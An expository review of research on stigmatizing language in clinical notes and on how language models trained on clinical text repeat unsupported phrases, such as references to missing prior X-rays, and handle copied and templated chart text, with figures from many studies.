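Coding notes by hand has not settled how common stigmatizing language is. *A qualitative analysis of stigmatizing language in birth admission clinical notes* (2023) found it in 61 of 1,117 hand-coded notes, or 5.4%. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. A figure above 40% for all stigmatizing language probably reflects a broad definition, as in Lee's study.

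*Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (2026) examined 93,107 notes from the largest city-run hospital system in the United States and found the most stigmatizing language in notes by social workers, counsellors and psychologists. Many of their patients had mental health or addiction problems. In a pilot project, the hospitals are changing "substance abuse" to "substance misuse" in their own note templates and screening forms. When the phrase came from a template, it doesn't show the attitude of the clinician who signed the note.

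### Differences by race

The racial gap appears under several of these methods, though its size varies. Himmelstein and colleagues found that notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain stigmatizing language than notes about White patients, a relative increase of about 27%. In Chicago, 1,264 of 11,192 Black patients (11.3%) had a negative descriptor in their notes, compared with 216 of 5,479 White patients (3.9%).

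Sun and colleagues adjusted that comparison for other characteristics and obtained an odds ratio of 2.54. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, where odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. For doubt, Beach and colleagues' adjusted odds ratio was 1.29 and Lee's was 1.21. These two ratios are similar, but they correspond to different absolute gaps. If 70% of White patients' notes contain a doubt term, Lee's ratio means that about 74% of Black patients' notes do. Beach's raw counts give about four extra notes per thousand.

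Beach and colleagues argue that their short list catches only the most explicit doubt and that the real gap is wider. Praise showed the reverse pattern. Notes about Black patients were less likely to call the patient a "good historian" (odds ratio 0.82), while notes about Asian patients were more likely to do so (1.30). However, terms for drug seeking were less common in notes about Black patients than about others. The researchers suggest that clinicians may know the stereotype and avoid the phrase.

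A higher rate of critical words does not prove prejudice by itself. Patients who can't afford their medicine miss more doses, and Himmelstein and colleagues had no data on income. If Black patients simply had more of the problems these words describe, the recommended neutral alternatives should also have appeared more often in their notes, but the researchers found that they did not. They also found almost no clustering by author, so a few prejudiced doctors can't account for the gap.

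Illness and treatment matter as well. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,326 patients. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain and, in the United States, mostly affects Black people. The odds of a negative descriptor for patients with the disease were 2.46 times those for Black patients without it, 1.96 times those for patients with chronic pain, and similar to those for patients with opioid use disorder. The researchers therefore suspect that opioid treatment attracts more of the stigma than race or pain does. A conference poster, *Words Matter: The Prevalence of Stigmatizing Language in the EHR*, reported no significant difference by race, but its common terms included "complain" and "compliance", which may be too ordinary to reveal a difference.

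The gap is in how often clinicians use these phrases. As far as anyone can measure, the phrases themselves don't differ by race. Harrigian and colleagues couldn't predict a patient's race any better from a model's numerical representation of the flagged word than from basic facts such as the medical specialty and the word itself. "Claims" looks the same in everyone's chart, so a developer can't find the bias in a training set by searching for racial terms.

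### What the wording does to the next reader

In 2018, Goddu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment. They randomly gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about the same fictional patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to hospital in severe pain. The notes contained the same medical facts but differed in wording. In the neutral note, he arrived "with 10/10 pain", and in the other, "stating he has 10/10 pain". According to *Beyond Words*, a guide for teaching medical students, the team took the wording from habits they had noticed in charts at their own institution.

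Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient. They averaged 20.6 on an attitude scale from 7 to 35, against 25.6 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose his pain treatment, which was scored from 2 (least intensive) to 7 (most intensive). Those who read the stigmatizing note averaged 5.56, and the others averaged 6.22. The difference of 0.66 is modest, about 13% of the scale's range, but it could mean a weaker painkiller or a smaller dose for someone in severe pain.

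This is good evidence that wording can affect treatment, because the study assigned the notes at random. But the participants were trainees answering a survey about an invented man, and about half of the people invited didn't respond. The stigmatizing note also combined mild wording like "stating" with much harsher phrases, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the effect and can't justify treating every "reports" or "denies" as harmful.

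Other experiments have found similar effects for addiction. *Words Matter* (Raney, Pal and colleagues, 2021) reports that mental health professionals who read about a "substance abuser" were more likely to judge the person's character and recommend punitive measures than those who read a gentler term. In 2025, Sheth and colleagues published a randomized trial of how stigmatizing language affects trainees' decisions about patients with substance use disorders. Huang and colleagues cite it alongside Goddu's study as evidence that clinicians manage patients less aggressively after reading such notes. They give no effect size for it, so of the two trials, only Goddu's shows how much treatment changes.

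Studies of real patients are harder to interpret. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* found that stigmatizing language in the records of a birth admission was associated with 23–60% higher odds of outcomes such as caesarean delivery, heavy bleeding and infection. But a difficult labour produces more notes and more disagreement between patient and staff, so the complication may have come before the wording.

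Wording can also affect care when patients read their own notes. Barcelona and colleagues' review includes a survey of 22,959 patients who had read their outpatient notes. About one in ten felt judged or offended by something they read. Beach and colleagues worry that patients who feel disbelieved will be less likely to come back or follow advice.

### When "noncompliant" is useful information

Many clinicians would object that some of these words record facts the next doctor needs. If a man's legs are swelling because he isn't taking his diuretic, a doctor who doesn't know this may double the dose, which could be dangerous once he starts taking it. Himmelstein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to document care accurately without words such as "nonadherence". Harrigian and colleagues see this as the main difference between stigmatizing notes and other abusive language, since clinicians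 have a duty to record awkward facts about their patients, while most abuse is better left unsaid.

The objection is factually right, but it is a weaker defence of the word. "Noncompliant" leaves out how many doses the patient missed and why, and a better sentence would include both. If the doctor doesn't know the reason, "missed about half his doses this month, reason unclear" still gives the next reader more information. It also takes longer to write, which matters to someone with ten notes to finish.

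Language that expresses doubt is harder to rewrite. Lee and colleagues suggest replacing "She claims her last drink was 3 weeks ago" with "Her last drink was 3 weeks ago". The new sentence is kinder, but it presents the patient's account as established fact. Alcohol withdrawal usually starts within a few days of the last drink, so a doctor judging that risk needs to know where the date came from. A language model summarizing the chart couldn't recover the source either. "She says her last drink was 3 weeks ago" keeps the source without implying disbelief, although Lee's method would count "says" as doubt too.

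Beach and colleagues would still let clinicians express doubt, since some patients misremember and a few lie. For a patient who gives an unclear history, they recommend a specific statement such as "patient is uncertain of some details" in place of "poor historian". Doctors can also be specific when they suspect dishonesty, for example by recording the blood alcohol result that contradicts a patient's claim of three weeks without alcohol.

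## Why do models repeat things the record does not support?

Some sentences in clinical text show where the information came from, such as "She says her last drink was 3 weeks ago," but many do not. A radiologist writes "unchanged" after looking at last month's X-ray, and a ward doctor tells a patient to double a dose after calling the pharmacist, but a model's training text may include neither the old X-ray nor the call. The model learns from many such examples how often clinicians write these sentences, then writes them at a similar rate for new patients, even though nothing in its input supports them. Researchers have shown this in X-ray reports and discharge instructions and have found several ways to reduce it.

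### Imitating a phrase without its reason

Suppose a model learns to write the radiologist's report from a single chest X-ray. In 30% of the training reports, the radiologist wrote "unchanged from prior" after comparing the image with an older one. The other 70% don't contain the phrase. The model never receives the older image, and nothing in the new one shows whether an older one exists, so it can only give the phrase the same probability, q, for every patient.

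The loss is then −ln(q) on the 30% of reports with the phrase and −ln(1 − q) on the rest:

average loss = −0.3 × ln(q) − 0.7 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "unchanged from prior" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.95 |

The loss is lowest when q is exactly 30%, where the slope, −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), is zero. A model that almost never mentioned images it had not received would be more trustworthy, but its loss would be more than twice as high, so training moves the model towards 30%. Training on more reports of the same kind won't change that, but adding the older image to the input would, because the model could then raise the probability when the two images match and lower it when they don't.

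The wording of the reports also depends on how the software picks words. If the model gives "unchanged" a 30% probability and the software draws words at random according to their probabilities, about 30% of reports will contain it. Some systems instead always take the most probable word, a method called greedy decoding. "Unchanged" then never appears if a single alternative has the other 70%, but it appears in every report if the 70% is split among several phrases, none of them above 25%.

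The 30% is close to a real figure. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports of MIMIC-CXR, the chest X-ray collection in the MIMIC series. They found "unchanged" in 28.5% of the reports, and at least one of 18 words that usually signal a comparison in 76.3%. The higher figure slightly overcounts comparisons, because "change" can also describe a single image, as in "emphysematous change".

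Radiologists may also mention that a condition is absent because the referring doctor asked about it, and a model that receives only the image isn't given that question. In *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at MIMIC-CXR reports that did not diagnose pneumonia. Radiologists explicitly ruled it out in 25.0% of these reports when the referral mentioned pneumonia, and in 8.9% when it didn't. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the figures were 42.7% and 9.1%. Without the referral, a model does best by writing "no pneumothorax" at a rate in between, which is too seldom when the doctor asked about it and too often when the doctor didn't. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave their models the referral text as well.

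### X-ray reports that cite missing X-rays

Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model called RadTex on MIMIC-CXR. The model received an X-ray without any earlier exams, yet 43.0% of its reports referred to one. The software picked words at random from the most likely candidates, so by the reasoning in the worked example, this rate should be close to the rate in the training reports. Nguyen and colleagues, using their own keywords, estimated that 52.6% of the training reports referred to an earlier exam.

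A radiologist who checks such a draft has to find and remove these references. A reader without the old image also can't tell from "Cardiac size is unchanged" whether the heart is enlarged, and a false "stable" could delay treatment.

Quigley and colleagues deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model from scratch. References to earlier exams fell by 99.8%, to fewer than one report in a thousand. The accuracy of the reported findings, measured by an F1 score that penalizes both missed and invented findings, fell by 4.0%. Part of this loss probably occurred because the deleted sentences also contained real findings, such as the fluid in "new fluid on the right compared with the prior study."

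The 99.8% figure is a little too high, because the researchers used the same filter to clean the training reports and to count the remaining references. A sample report from the final model still describes the contours of the central chest as "stable in appearance", which the filter would miss.

Rewriting sentences keeps more information than deleting them. Ramesh and colleagues had already tried this in 2022. They point out that "no interval change from prior CT" can be deleted, but "heart size is stable" has to become a statement about the heart's current size. A program that reads only the text can't always supply that statement, because the report may not say how big the heart was. The team tried rewriting with GPT-3 but estimated that the whole collection would cost $16,560, even with a smaller model picking out the sentences that needed changes. They instead used a cheaper program that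 deleted individual words. An existing report-generation system retrained on the edited reports scored slightly better against test reports that medical annotators had edited by hand.

### Training on pairs

Preference training works on a finished model. Developers show it two versions of a text, one better than the other, and adjust its weights to favour the better one. The common method, direct preference optimization, uses this loss:

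loss = −ln σ(β × (rise of the better version − rise of the worse version))

The "rise" is how much the logarithm of a version's probability has increased since preference training began. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the gap between the two versions' rises widens. Unlike ordinary training, this loss doesn't reward the model for matching how often a phrase occurs.

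In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used 19,806 radiologists' reports to train a model to prefer versions from which GPT-4 had removed comparisons with earlier exams over the originals. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 1.34 lines per report that seemed to cite an earlier exam. Afterwards it wrote between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on how heavily the loss weighted the lines that GPT-4 had changed.

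The setting with the biggest reduction was less accurate. In a blind review of 33 cases, reviewers found a major error in 85% of its reports, compared with 64% before preference training. The rates for the other two settings were 64% and 70%. With only 33 cases, small differences mean little, but the underlying model was weak, with major errors in 64% of its reports.

Banerjee and colleagues also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way on the cleaned reports, but this barely helped, and it still wrote 1.28 such lines per report. They concluded that better data alone can't solve the problem. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation, that the model was imitating references left in the cleaned reports. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of them, leaving 23,169 suspect lines in 19,806 reports, or about 1.2 per report. When Quigley and colleagues cleaned their reports more thoroughly and retrained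 from the start, the references almost disappeared. Preference training can work even with poorly cleaned reports because it can make a phrase less frequent in the model's output than in the training text.

### Supplying the missing exam

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, left the comparisons in the training reports and added what the radiologists had been looking at. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on X-rays together with the referral question, other context and up to two earlier exams. When tested without the added information, the model used comparison words in 10.7% of findings sections, compared with 22.9% for a version trained on single images. For the impression, the radiologist's short conclusion, the shares were 25.8% and 43.8%.

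As in the worked example, this helps because "unchanged" mostly appears in the new training set when the input contains an earlier exam, so the model is less likely to write it without one. The probability doesn't drop to zero, perhaps because radiologists sometimes compared the image with scans that the collection lacks. The keyword count also includes words such as "new" and "developing", which don't always refer to an earlier exam. Accuracy changed by only about one point on the main test sets.

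In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained without comparisons loses the ability to write "worsened" even when it receives the old image. They leave the weights alone and adjust the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. They use pairs of reports with and without historical wording to find the direction in which the activations differ, then shift them the other way while the model writes. Hospitals that want a model to describe real change need something like this method, which they could switch off whenever an earlier exam is available. The effect on MIMIC-CXR was modest: a classifier's estimate that a report referred to the past fell by about a fifth. The method also worked less well on a model with a different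 design.

### Discharge instructions

The mechanism is easy to see in radiology because the missing evidence is a single image. For discharge instructions, the missing evidence could be anywhere in the chart or in an unrecorded conversation.

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared 100 sets of doctors' instructions to patients, from MIMIC-IV, with the brief hospital course, the part of the discharge summary that describes the stay for other doctors. Two final-year medical students marked every statement in the instructions that the hospital course did not support, and found 286.

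Most of the 286 unsupported details were not mistakes by the doctors. Only 15 contradicted the hospital course, and none contradicted general medical knowledge. The rest, such as a condition, a date or a drug, were simply missing from the hospital course. The doctor may have known them from another part of the chart, or may have changed the plan just before the patient left. The researchers withheld the rest of the chart to keep the marking manageable, so they probably counted too many details as unsupported. The marking also involved judgement, and the students independently agreed on only about half of the marks.

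For training, the source of the doctor's knowledge matters more than whether the doctor was right. Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the 100 original examples and another on the same examples with the unsupported statements removed or replaced. On 20 new patients, the first copy wrote 2.60 unsupported statements per summary and the second wrote 1.55. Both left out about the same number of key facts (3.77 and 3.73) and wrote summaries of similar length, so the second did not make fewer unsupported statements by writing less.

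One example is a made-up patient who takes metformin for diabetes. The model trained on the originals told her to increase the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day. Nothing in the hospital course supported this advice, and a patient might well follow it. A doctor who writes that sentence has usually just changed the prescription, but the model had only learned that discharge instructions often contain sentences like it.

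They also tested GPT-4, which they did not fine-tune. It wrote 14 unsupported statements in 20 summaries with five of the original examples in its prompt, 8 with five cleaned examples, and 9 with none. GPT-4 did worse with the clinicians' original examples than with none, but a gap of five or six statements could be chance. The result for Llama is stronger, with totals of 52 and 31.

Automatic scores did not show any of this. An older model trained on 80,140 of the doctors' texts scored highest because its wording was closest to theirs. But when the two students rated consistency with the source, that model got the same middling score as the doctors' own instructions, while GPT-4 did significantly better. Alqahtani and colleagues used the same kind of automatic scoring for their discharge models.

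### Fine-tuning against preference training

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, repeated the experiment in May 2026 on the same task with a newer, smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Clinicians marked the errors without knowing which model had written each summary. The table splits the totals into statements that the hospital course did not support and statements that contradicted it.

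| Version of the model | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no extra training | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the number of unsupported statements but left the number of contradictions about the same. The increase was largest for the details that matter most, with unsupported procedures rising from 2 to 11, drugs from 1 to 8 and conditions from 8 to 15. Imitating doctors' instructions would produce this pattern, because those instructions are full of facts from outside the hospital course but seldom contradict it. The contradictions probably have another cause, since neither kind of training changed them much.

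Clinicians rated the fine-tuned model's fluency at 4.53 out of 5, up from 4.05, but its consistency with the source fell from 4.08 to 3.03. Errors in fluent text could be harder for a busy doctor to catch when checking the draft.

The preference training needed no human labels. The model wrote a summary, a program flagged medical terms that did not match the source, and the model revised the text. The first draft and the revision became a training pair. The flagging program, MedCat, is crude. When Hegselmann and colleagues built a detector on it, only 3.4% of the detector's flags on model-written summaries were correct. Training on these pairs still cut the total from 29 to 15.

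Imitating clinicians' instructions can't be the only source of unsupported statements. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, made 36 errors in the same test without any fine-tuning on these texts. Its summaries scored higher for relevance than those of the prompted Llama, so it may have made more errors partly because it included more information. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge instructions should still expect smoother text with more invented detail, unless it cleans the examples first or adds preference training.

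### Templated normal findings

A model can also repeat a common phrase when it has the evidence but can't interpret it well. Suppose 3% of chest scans show a certain abnormality and the model can barely detect it. The model then minimizes its loss by giving "no abnormality" a probability of about 97%. With greedy decoding, it will write this for every scan, including the 3% that show the abnormality.

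Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, found this pattern in four openly available models that write chest CT reports. They call it template collapse because the models produced a small set of generic reports for very different patients. The models reported between 0% and 8.8% of the cases present for the rarest quarter of the findings tested, and 19% to 30% for the most common quarter. Their reports still scored well on similarity to radiologists' wording.

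The team's own system first runs a classifier for 18 specific findings, and then a language model writes the report. The system caught 62.8% of the rare cases. Its reports resembled the radiologists' wording less, and it raised more false alarms than the most cautious of the four models.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 report-writing models with a fixed description of a normal patient, written without looking at any image. Most of the 13 CT models made more clinically significant errors than this template, because they added more unsupported abnormal findings than they correctly reported. Several chest X-ray models did better than the template. In the CT study by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, models leaned towards normal reports but also over-reported common findings. The two CT studies could be consistent, because a model that writes findings at their usual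 rates whatever the scan shows would both lean towards normal reports and add unsupported abnormal findings.

Training text also affects which normal findings a model mentions, and radiologists often leave these findings out of their reports. *SemEnrich* (2026) describes a procedure that added missing normal findings to 58.8% of MIMIC-CXR training reports, including "normal heart size" to 22.0% of them. The model trained on these reports wrote statements of normal findings that the model trained on the original reports left out. A radiologist can check such statements against the image.

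Nobody can check an old physical examination that way, and observers in emergency departments could confirm only about half of the examinations that residents documented. A model that learns to write bedside notes from a patient's history and test results would probably learn to add a full normal examination, since so many training notes have one and nothing in the input shows whether anyone examined the patient. None of these studies tested this, and the CT results may not fully apply. The cellulitis patient's note states the diagnosis, which is a much stronger signal than a faint shadow on a scan, so a good model might well avoid "skin without redness or rash", but it would have no such reason to leave out "ears normal".

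### Defensive hedges

Defensive sentences could spread in the same way. If 40% of training notes about patients who want to go home contain the sentence "I discussed at length the risks of leaving," a model without a record of the conversation will tend to write it for about 40% of such patients. The chart would then document a warning that perhaps nobody gave, and a lawyer might later rely on it.

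Doctors write hedges such as "pneumonia cannot be excluded" partly because the evidence is weak and partly to protect themselves. A model that can't tell these two kinds of hedge apart would learn to hedge about as often as an average doctor, even where the evidence is good.

The closest evidence again comes from Nguyen and colleagues. X-ray reports often record that the radiologist phoned the findings to a named doctor at a stated time, which protects the radiologist as well as the patient. In addition, 10.5% of the training reports contained recommendations, such as a follow-up scan. The researchers classed both as content that a model can't infer from the image and tried to remove it from the training text, but 7.3% of the reports still contained recommendations. They measured all such content invented by their models as a single figure, so the rate of invented phone calls is unknown.

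None of these studies trained a model on defensive wording and measured how much of it the model reproduced. Hegselmann and colleagues' design would suit this question. Researchers could mark the defensive sentences in 100 notes, train one copy of a model with them and one without, and count the defensive sentences each copy writes. The marking would be hard because clinicians' motives are often mixed. Hedges in radiology reports would be easier to start with, since Corbière and colleagues' software already grades whether a report states a finding as definite, probable or possible.

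## What does repeated text do to a model?

If the cellulitis patient's doctors copy "Started IV antibiotics yesterday" from the day 2 note into every note through day 10, the chart contains the sentence nine times, though it was true only on day 2. A model trained on the chart learns from all nine copies, and a model that reads the chart to answer a question has all nine in its input. Repetition makes text easier to memorize, takes up space and costs money. In most tests it has reduced accuracy only slightly, but few of those tests involved repeated text that was false.

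### Training on many copies

Each copy of a sentence adds its own loss during training. The antibiotics sentence appears nine times and the day's pain score appears once, so predicting the antibiotics sentence slightly better reduces the total loss nine times as much as the same improvement on the pain score. With enough copies, the model can recite the passage.

Researchers first measured the effects of repetition in web text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a standard collection of web pages. Models trained on the deduplicated collection emitted memorized text about a tenth as often. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that a model trained on the deduplicated collection had memorized 1.2% of passages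 with fewer than 35 copies, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the original. Deduplication no longer helped for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the software misses near-copies. Doctors often edit clinical templates slightly, which produces many near-copies.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, continued the pretraining of an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes from American family practices. They then gave the model roughly what an appointment reminder contains (the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the doctor and the practice) and let it write the rest of the note. In 95.9% of attempts, the output included at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's real notes.

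Much of the copied text was harmless. Template wording such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath" made up 36% of the copied tokens, and 45% of the copied passages also occurred in other patients' notes. Of the copied passages that were both medically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that copy-forward makes private facts easier to memorize. That is likely, but each of the other 62.5% occurred in only one note, and the researchers did not train a second model on notes without the repeats. They also kept patients' names in the training text, which most developers would remove.

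Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe the recall of template text as "uninformative" memorization. They found that a medical model kept most of its memorized text after fine-tuning on exam questions, so a hospital can't rely on fine-tuning to remove old boilerplate.

Removing repeated text before training saves a lot of computing. In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023) deleted repeated sentences from about 4 million intensive care notes, which cut the collection by 41%, from 1.90 to 1.12 billion tokens. They then trained ClinicalBERT and a small GatorTron further on samples of the original or shortened notes and tested how well the models sorted patients by smoking status. Removing the repeats made a negligible difference to the F1 scores,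 which range from 0 to 1. ClinicalBERT scored 0.608 with the shortened notes and 0.604 with the originals, while GatorTron scored 0.654 and 0.665.

Deduplicating the notes that the models had to classify did much more harm. ClinicalBERT's score fell from 0.529 to 0.466 and GatorTron's from 0.648 to 0.437. The program had deleted 96% of the text, probably including most mentions of smoking. The same sentence about smoking can appear in hundreds of charts, and a model may still need it to classify a particular patient.

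Landi and colleagues also trained a classifier to find stock sentences that serve legal or billing purposes, such as "I have fully participated in the care of this patient". Deleting these, along with repeats inside single notes, removed only 1.6% of the tokens. This figure is the nearest thing to a measurement of defensive text, and it suggests that stock legal phrases make up little of the text. It doesn't cover defensive sentences that a doctor writes for one patient, such as a warning about the risks of leaving.

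### Less room for the rest of the chart

Older models could take in very little text. NYUTron cut notes off at 512 tokens, and *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* (2023) reports that the median note in its own data had 1,019. A note of that length would lose about half its text. Doctors usually write the plan last, so the model might receive a pasted history and no plan.

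If a share r of a chart is repeated text, removing it lets an input of fixed length hold 1/(1 − r) times as much of the patient's history, or twice as much when half the chart is repeated. Some current models accept a million tokens, so fewer charts are too long for them, but every token still costs money. A model may also do better with less text. In *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues, 2020), models trained on selected valuable parts of the notes predicted readmission and death in hospital better than models trained on the full notes.

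### Notes from other years and hospitals

The amount of copying changes over time and differs between hospitals, as figures from Penn and from Rule and colleagues show. A model trained on notes from 2015 would receive a different mixture of text in 2020, even if the patients were the same. A model could also learn to treat a sentence in one ward's heart failure template as a sign that the patient will return to hospital, then do worse once the ward rewrites the template. Cahoon and colleagues describe this risk, which others have documented in medical imaging, but didn't test whether removing templates helps a model work at a new hospital.

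Repetition can change a prediction even when it adds no information. Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, trained models for four prediction tasks on a public collection of hospital records. Removing redundant text by either of two methods rarely made the models' predictions worse and sometimes made them significantly better. Adding duplicate notes to patients' records made some correct predictions wrong. The models were of an older type, each trained on labelled cases for a single task. In later tests, repeated text has mostly done little harm.

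### How TRACE shortens a chart

In the largest of these tests, Cahoon and colleagues developed TRACE, a program that removes copied and templated text before a model reads the chart. TRACE uses provenance metadata, Epic's log of each note's sources, to retrieve each source and compare it with the finished note. It finds the longest stretch of characters the two share, then repeats the search in the text on either side, ignoring matches shorter than 50 characters. Finally, it deletes the templated passages and all but the first instance of each copied passage.

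A second step, which works without the log, divides notes into sentences and paragraphs of at least 50 characters, not counting spaces. It treats any that appear in the charts of more than five patients as templates, and any that appear more than once in one patient's chart as copies.

In the invented note, TRACE would delete the 85-character normal examination if the log listed its template. If the doctor had pasted the opening description of the patient and the antibiotics sentence together, TRACE would delete both from the day 4 note and keep them in the day 2 note, where they were true. Without the log, the second step would still delete the opening description, but it would leave the antibiotics sentence in the day 4 note because that sentence has only 33 characters.

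Two doctors checked samples of the text that TRACE marked as templated, without knowing how the researchers had chosen each passage. They judged 0.3% to 6.6% of the characters to be the note writer's own words, but could not decide about another 7% to 16%. TRACE also found 86% of the template text that annotators had marked by hand. Copied text made up about four-fifths of what TRACE flagged, but the researchers did not check how well it identifies copied text because no reliable reference exists.

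TRACE removed 47.3% of the characters, about 220,000 tokens per patient, from the charts of 1,000 random Stanford patients. Steinkamp and colleagues found about the same share of duplicate text at Penn by a different method. In MIMIC-III, which has no log, TRACE removed only 12%.

### Shorter charts, similar answers

Cahoon and colleagues then compared models on the original and shortened notes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched charts for 13 facts about liver transplant patients and 7 facts about deliveries. With the shortened notes, its average F1 score rose by 0.004 for the transplant facts and fell by 0.009 for the delivery facts. Deleting the same amount of text at random hurt performance more, so TRACE seems to remove the less useful half of the words. The table shows the results for predictions.

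| Prediction | Text removed | F1, original notes | F1, shortened notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival five years after liver transplant | 24% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Heavy bleeding after birth | 31% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Readmission, Stanford | 30% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Readmission, Boston (MIMIC-III) | 12% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

No score moved by more than about two points out of 100. But the two readmission models became more likely to flag a patient, so they caught more true readmissions and raised more false alarms. The bleeding model became less likely to flag a patient. A hospital would need to reset its alarm thresholds after introducing TRACE.

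The tests also removed less text than the headline figure of 47.3%, because none of these groups lost more than 31% on average. Accuracy did not fall consistently among the patients whose charts lost the most text, which is reassuring, but nobody has tested it on the charts that shrank by 47.3%.

In these tests, bloat raised costs and took up space more than it reduced accuracy. At September 2026 prices, leaving out 220,000 tokens saves between $0.17 and $2.20 each time a model reads a whole chart. Cahoon and colleagues project that Stanford, at one question per patient visit, would save a net $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years, depending on the model. Running TRACE on all 3 million or so patients would cost about $13,400 at first and $1,200 a year after that. The projection assumes that every question requires the whole chart. Duke's assistant was much cheaper to run when it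 read only recent notes, so a hospital that limits how far back the model reads would save much less.

### Ventilator settings

Repeated text may matter more for treatment decisions made every few hours than for a single prediction, because the doctor needs to know what has changed. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with MIMIC-III records of 10,125 intensive care stays in which patients were on a ventilator. The study used reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The program chose ventilator settings every four hours. It earned reward when low blood oxygen rose and lost reward for very large breaths or high oxygen concentrations.

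One version of the program received only measurements such as heart rate and blood gases, and another also received the notes as written. For two more versions, the researchers split the notes into repeated and new content and gave the program both parts. By four methods of estimating reward from past records, both split versions did better than the version without notes. They also did better than the version with unsplit notes, by 0.14 to 0.69 points of reward. The unsplit notes gave no consistent benefit over no notes.

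One patient's record shows what may have gone wrong. A respiratory note described a stable patient who needed no ventilator changes. Four hours later, a nursing note added a planned operation, a possible transfusion and abnormal clotting tests, but the patient's breathing was unchanged. The program with unsplit notes switched to a larger breath size, while the others and the real clinician kept the same settings. Here the repeated information that the patient was stable was useful, which is a reason to label old text rather than delete it.

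These are estimates from old records, and no patient received the recommended settings. Weng and colleagues also condensed each text component to 64 numbers, so the split versions described the notes with 128 numbers and the unsplit version with 64. Part of the gain could come from that extra detail.

### When the repeated text is wrong

Suppose a doctor writes "history of lupus" in 2019 after an ambiguous blood test, and a specialist rules lupus out in 2021, but other doctors keep pasting the old history until 2026. A model that reads the chart receives dozens of statements that the patient has lupus and one that she doesn't. In the text alone, copies of one mistake can look like independent confirmation from many doctors. TRACE might help if doctors had pasted the phrase as part of a longer passage, because it would then delete the later copies and keep the 2019 entry and the 2021 correction.

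Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing models on a false diagnosis repeated over years. The closest study is *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), which had models summarize 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. One part of the study padded the records with copied or template text, up to half of the total. The summaries stayed about as good, although padding with AI-written summaries made them slightly worse. The padding contained no deliberate errors.

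In another part of the study, the researchers used a model to insert one mention of a diagnosis absent from the record, with a hedge such as "possible". The diagnosis appeared in 2.5% to 31.2% of summaries, depending on the model and on how often the diagnosis accompanies the patient's main illness. The models nearly always kept the hedge, and the usual quality scores barely changed. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought the record did not support the diagnosis in 14. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician expected five to lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care.

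When doctors copy an error for years, it appears many times and may lose its hedge, as when "possible lupus" becomes "lupus". The repetition and the lost hedge would both plausibly make a model more likely to repeat the error, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. A follow-up could plant the same false diagnosis in one, five or twenty notes, with and without a later correction. It would need records that include office visits over several years, which MIMIC-III lacks.

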